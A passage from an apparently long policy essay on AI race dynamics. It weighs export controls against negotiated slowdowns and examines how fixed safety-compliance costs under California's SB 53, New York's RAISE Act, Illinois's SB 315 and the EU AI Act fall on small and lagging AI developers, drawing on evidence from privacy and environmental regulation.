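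The time available may also be too short to make the risk very small. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would take many years of slower development. Even if the leader in the example above stopped completely, the rival would close the seven-month gap in only 14 months. Lifland concludes that the United States would probably need an agreement with China, however well American companies coordinated with each other.

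Trying to widen the lead could make that agreement harder to reach. A country that can't buy chips may see the controls as an attempt to keep it permanently behind, and spend more on its own chips and AI programme. The controls widen the gap but may also increase enmity, and in Stafford and colleagues' model, a modest increase in the gap combined with a large increase in enmity could raise the risk. A gap wide enough to make the laggard give up would lower the risk, but the measured gap of seven months is far smaller than that.

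Supporters of controls can reply that China would compete hard with or without them, and that a slower rival is less dangerous than an equally hostile one with more chips. Amodei also rejects a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This is a high-enmity view of the race, in which losing is so bad that slowing down is acceptable only while the lead is secure.

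Lifland would change the order of the steps. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the lead allowed, while trying to slow China down. Pausing first would shrink the US lead if the talks failed, a risk that starting with controls avoids, though at the risk of giving China a reason to doubt that the United States wants both countries to slow down.

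## Whether fixed safety costs fall harder on smaller and lagging developers

Export controls are meant to slow lagging developers, but safety laws could also slow them unintentionally, because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small budget. American states have tried to avoid this by exempting developers with low revenue from the most demanding duties. But a low-revenue developer can have a powerful model, and an exempt developer can still affect everyone else's safety.

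### Money, computing power and time

A hypothetical safety programme might cost $50 million a year: $25 million for a team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, $20 million to protect model weights from theft and $5 million for outside audits. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 10 percent of it on the programme, while a developer with $70 billion would spend about 0.07 percent. The larger developer probably needs a bigger programme, since it has more models, staff and data centres to protect. But even if it spent ten times as much, it would spend only about 0.7 percent of its revenue.

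Revenue can understate what a developer can afford. A start-up with $20 million in sales might spend $2 billion of its investors' money in a year, and a $50 million safety programme would take 2.5 percent of that spending.

Some safety costs grow with the developer's size. Suppose every developer has to move a fifth of its research computing power to safety work. If quadrupling computing power doubles the pace of progress, as Gan assumes, each developer slows by about 11 percent, whatever its size. A developer that was seven months behind the leader would be nearly eight months behind, because it would need longer to make the same progress.

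How much a delay hurts a developer depends mostly on how close its nearest rival is. In the next example, one developer has to wait a month and a half and its rival doesn't. The difference between their finishing times also depends on luck, and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of three months.

| Position before the delay | Chance of finishing first | Chance after the delay |
|---|---|---|
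| 3 months ahead | 84% | 69% |
| Level | 50% | 31% |
| 3 months behind | 16% | 7% |
| 6 months behind | 2% | 0.6% |
| 12 months behind | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

If finishing first is worth $10 billion, the delay costs a developer that was tied for the lead about $1.9 billion, nearly 40 times the cost of the safety programme. A developer that was a year behind loses almost nothing, because it had almost no chance of winning. A rich company in a close race may therefore object much more to a short waiting period than to an expensive audit.

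If all developers have to wait equally long, as American developers would under Amodei's proposed waiting period, they still finish in the same order.

A delay can still hurt a small developer that is short of cash. A start-up with $120 million left that spends $20 million a month will run out in six months, so a month and a half without a new product uses up a quarter of that time.

### Why small and lagging are different

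A fixed cost is a burden on developers with small budgets, and those developers don't always have weak models. Meta and Alibaba don't usually lead the capability rankings, but both could pay for the $50 million programme many times over, so it wouldn't slow either company much.

A small company can also be ahead in one field. A firm with $30 million in revenue might have the best model for designing proteins, and that model could be more dangerous in that field than anything a much larger developer has built. But the safety programme would cost more than the firm's entire revenue.

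California's main AI safety law, SB 53, treats smaller and lagging developers together. In its findings, legislators say they want to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They add that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose a catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need further legislation.

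### Which duties start at what size

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same revenue threshold.

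| Law | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Report on each new model; incident reports; no retaliation against whistleblowers | Public safety framework; summaries of risk assessments; regular reports to the state on risks from internal use |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | Report on each new model; incident reports | Public safety framework; payments to fund oversight |
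| **Illinois, SB 315** | Basic duties similar to California's | Public safety framework and an annual independent audit, both from 2028 |

The basic duties under California's SB 53 cost little to meet. A developer must publish a report on each new model covering matters such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, but can include this in a document it would publish anyway. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large developers.

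The framework costs more, but the developer largely decides how much more. It must explain how it approaches ten subjects, including outside testing, security and the risks of using its models internally, and then follow through. SB 53 sets no minimum budget or level of testing, so a company can comply cheaply by promising little. Promising more adds expense and increases the risk of a penalty for falling short.

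New York's law originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. It also covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, if their training cost more than $5 million. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, replaced the spending test with the revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

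A start-up that had spent $300 million on training but earned only $50 million would have counted as large under the old test but doesn't under the new one. Distillation lets laggards copy some of a leader's abilities cheaply, possibly without using enough computing power to count as frontier developers.

The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, however small the company is. The Act calls for simpler ways for small firms to comply, but a start-up with a powerful model and almost no sales would still have the heaviest duties in Europe and only the basic ones in California.

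Illinois is the strictest of the three states because it requires an annual audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this requirement with the California, New York and EU rules, which rely more on developers' own reports. An audit is the clearest example of a fixed cost, since even a small developer needs an auditor who understands frontier models.

Audits could be expensive if few firms can do them. An earlier version of California's SB 53 required audits only from 2030, to give what a State Assembly committee analysis called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. Illinois's requirement starts in 2028. Daniel Didech, a sponsor of the Illinois bill, said that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could already do the work, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.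 If he is wrong and auditors are scarce, the richest developers will probably hire the best ones first.

Nobody yet knows what these laws cost in practice, because the first Illinois audits are still to come. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system, which it assumed to be worth about €170,000, would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. These figures are for applications such as software that screens job candidates, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of auditing a frontier developer.

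### What happens just above the line

A developer that passes $500 million in revenue takes on all the extra duties at once. If it had no existing safety programme and the duties cost $50 million a year, it would be worse off than a company just below that threshold. If half of each additional dollar of revenue were profit, it would need another $100 million in revenue to cover that cost.

This could give a developer a reason to keep its revenue just below the threshold, but few AI companies would turn customers away to save $50 million. A company whose revenue doubles every year grows from $500 million to $600 million in about three months.

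Complying with a safety law also adds less cost for a developer that already has a safety programme. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all developers reported enough. A laggard that had done only the minimum may therefore have to spend more to comply than a leader of the same size that already had a programme.

Because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year, a developer can also far exceed the threshold before the extra duties begin. A lab that earned $400 million last year doesn't count as large this year, even if it now earns $400 million a month and has the world's most capable model.

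California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to keep them up to date with the frontier. Raising the computing threshold would exempt developers that are far behind, but their models wouldn't become less dangerous just because rivals had built better ones. If the state raised the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations, a lagging developer could release a model as capable as those the law was written for without having any duties under it.

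### Evidence from privacy and environmental rules

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, became enforceable on 25 May 2018. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied how it affected the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They scanned more than 27,000 popular websites as a visitor from France, just before the deadline and regularly until December, and recorded which vendors each site used.

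A week after the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4, a fall of about 15 percent. Sites mostly kept the big vendors, so the market became more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares, which reaches 10,000 when one company has the whole market. The index rose 17 percent overall, from 146 to 171, and 25 percent in advertising, where regulators were paying most attention. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9 percent of the time.

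By the end of 2018, overall concentration had returned to its starting level, but advertising was still 6 percent more concentrated than before. Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group of websites that the law didn't affect, so they trust the sudden change in the first week more than the later figures. The effect may have faded partly because the use of vendors had already been growing before the law, or because regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020.

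The small vendors may have lost business because customers considered large vendors better or legally safer, rather than because they couldn't afford to comply. The same could happen in AI if banks and hospitals prefer a developer with a well-known auditor. An exemption from audits would then save a small developer money but leave it with no audit to show customers.

Environmental rules are a closer match for fixed safety costs because they often require factories to buy expensive equipment. The US Congress passed strict laws on air and water pollution in 1970 and 1972. *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation* summarises Pashigian's study of American manufacturing, published in full in 1984. He compared the 20 industries that spent the most on pollution control, relative to their output, with the 20 that spent the least and with a wider group of 220.

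The number of plants in the high-cost industries rose by 9 percent between 1963 and 1967, but fell by 6 percent between 1972 and 1977. Small plants' share of these industries grew from 25 percent in 1958 to 30 percent in 1972, then fell back to 25 percent by 1977. In the low-cost industries, small plants' share rose between 1972 and 1977. After allowing for energy prices, market growth and workplace safety rules, Pashigian estimated that small plants would have had about 32 percent of the high-cost industries in 1977 without environmental regulation.

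Later research with more detailed data found the opposite pattern in plants' spending. *Do Environmental Regulations Disproportionately Affect Small Businesses?* (Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian, 2013) used more than 320,000 annual plant records between 1974 and 2005 and found that larger plants spent more per unit of output on controlling pollution. It also describes a 1986 study by Evans, who criticised Pashigian for relying on industry averages and found that costs per employee tended to be higher in larger plants in 375 of 403 industries.

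Both findings can be right. Lawmakers may exempt small plants, and inspectors may visit them less often. In Becker and colleagues' data, 51 percent of plants with fewer than 50 employees reported spending nothing on pollution control, compared with 5 percent of those with at least 1,000. Small plants that couldn't afford to comply may also have closed and dropped out of the data. Some federal standards were stricter for new plants than for existing ones, which could have kept small newcomers out even if small existing plants paid little to comply.

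*Environmental regulation and firm size*, a study of five Indian states, suggests that the size of the regulatory burden matters too. It compares sectors with the same potential to pollute after a reform eased the rules for some of them. Reducing a high burden to an intermediate one brought in smaller firms, but reducing an intermediate burden to a low one had no effect. If AI is similar, a $5 million audit might not keep any developers out of the industry, even if a $50 million programme would.

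### The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

Critics of AI regulation often argue that large developers support it because it keeps smaller rivals out. This is plausible because a company with $70 billion in annual revenue could spend $50 million a year to hinder a competitor, and that would be less than 0.1% of its revenue. Pashigian raised the same suspicion about environmental rules for factories. Owners of large plants disliked the rules, but the rules stopped small plants from gaining market share, and he wondered whether some owners had foreseen this.

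Large developers also influence the details of safety rules. According to Rewind 93.5, Illinois lawmakers amended SB 315 in response to concerns from Anthropic and others, clarifying who could carry out audits, what the audits should include and how to protect confidential information. This is weak evidence of an attempt to shut out rivals, because any company facing an audit would want the same clarifications. The whole industry did not want the rule, either. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

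The revenue threshold is harder to reconcile with the charge that such laws are meant to protect incumbents, because it exempts smaller rivals from the most expensive requirements. New York's final version also exempted some developers that the original would have covered. Companies with revenue just above $500 million have the most reason to complain, because they have the same duties as rivals more than a hundred times their size.

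Laggards can also save money by learning from leaders. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, so a newcomer can start from documents that took others years to write, and it can use public tests instead of designing its own. If copying cut the cost of the $50 million programme to $20 million, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 4 percent of its revenue on the programme instead of 10 percent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as substantially harmonised, so a laggard can comply with all of them through much the same programme.

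However, some of the most expensive precautions are hard to copy. A lagging developer still has to hire its own security staff and pay its own auditor. SB 53 also lets developers leave trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity or public safety out of the safety documents they publish, and this may include the most useful details of a test for biological weapons. Governments could help by running such tests themselves or sharing them privately with developers.

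### What a burdened laggard does next

A laggard that can't easily afford a fixed safety cost may leave the race. In Gan's model, having fewer developers lowers the risk, but in Polborn's, losing one can make the rest more reckless. The effect on safety also depends on which developer leaves. A fixed cost drives out developers that are short of money, so a careful start-up may close while a rich but careless laggard stays.

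If the laggard complies, the leader may become safer as well. In the 2013 model with full enmity, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2, because its rival might take no precautions at all. If the law required a safety level of at least 0.3, the laggard could not go lower, so the leader could raise its own level to 0.5 and still win. The risk of disaster would fall from 80 to 50 percent. This calculation extends the published model and assumes that the law enforces a minimum safety level, which a law that only makes each developer follow its own framework may not do.

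A laggard might instead sell itself to a larger company or merge with another laggard. The lead over the next developer may grow if the leader buys it, but shrinks if two laggards merge and their combined capability is closer to the leader's. In the same model, a merger that cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 would also halve the leader's safety. But a merger can bring a small lab under stricter rules. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so a frontier developer with almost no sales becomes a "large" one if its new owner had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

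Evasion is the most dangerous response in this model, because a legal minimum that only the leader obeys can be worse than none. Suppose the leader obeys the minimum of 0.3 but the laggard secretly ignores it. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, the laggard can win with a safety level just under 0.1. The risk is then slightly over 90 percent, compared with 80 percent without the law.

The state laws apply to any frontier developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, so a developer could not easily avoid them by moving abroad. A laggard could more easily stay below the computing limit by distilling a leader's model, or write a framework that promises very little. It could also break the rules and accept the penalty.

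The penalties are small compared with the cost of a serious safety programme. A developer that skipped the $50 million programme would have to pay California's maximum fine of $1 million 50 times in a year to lose what it saved. Illinois allows fines of up to $3 million per violation, according to Rewind 93.5, so it would take 17 maximum fines there. Like fixed safety costs, capped fines favour large companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of $500 million but only about 0.001 percent of $70 billion.

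Fines under the GDPR can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, which would be $20 million for the smaller developer and $2.8 billion for the larger one. Such fines put similar pressure on both, but only if regulators impose them. In the industry that Johnson and colleagues studied, the first fines came two and a half years after the compliance deadline, and by then websites had long since returned to using as many vendors as before.
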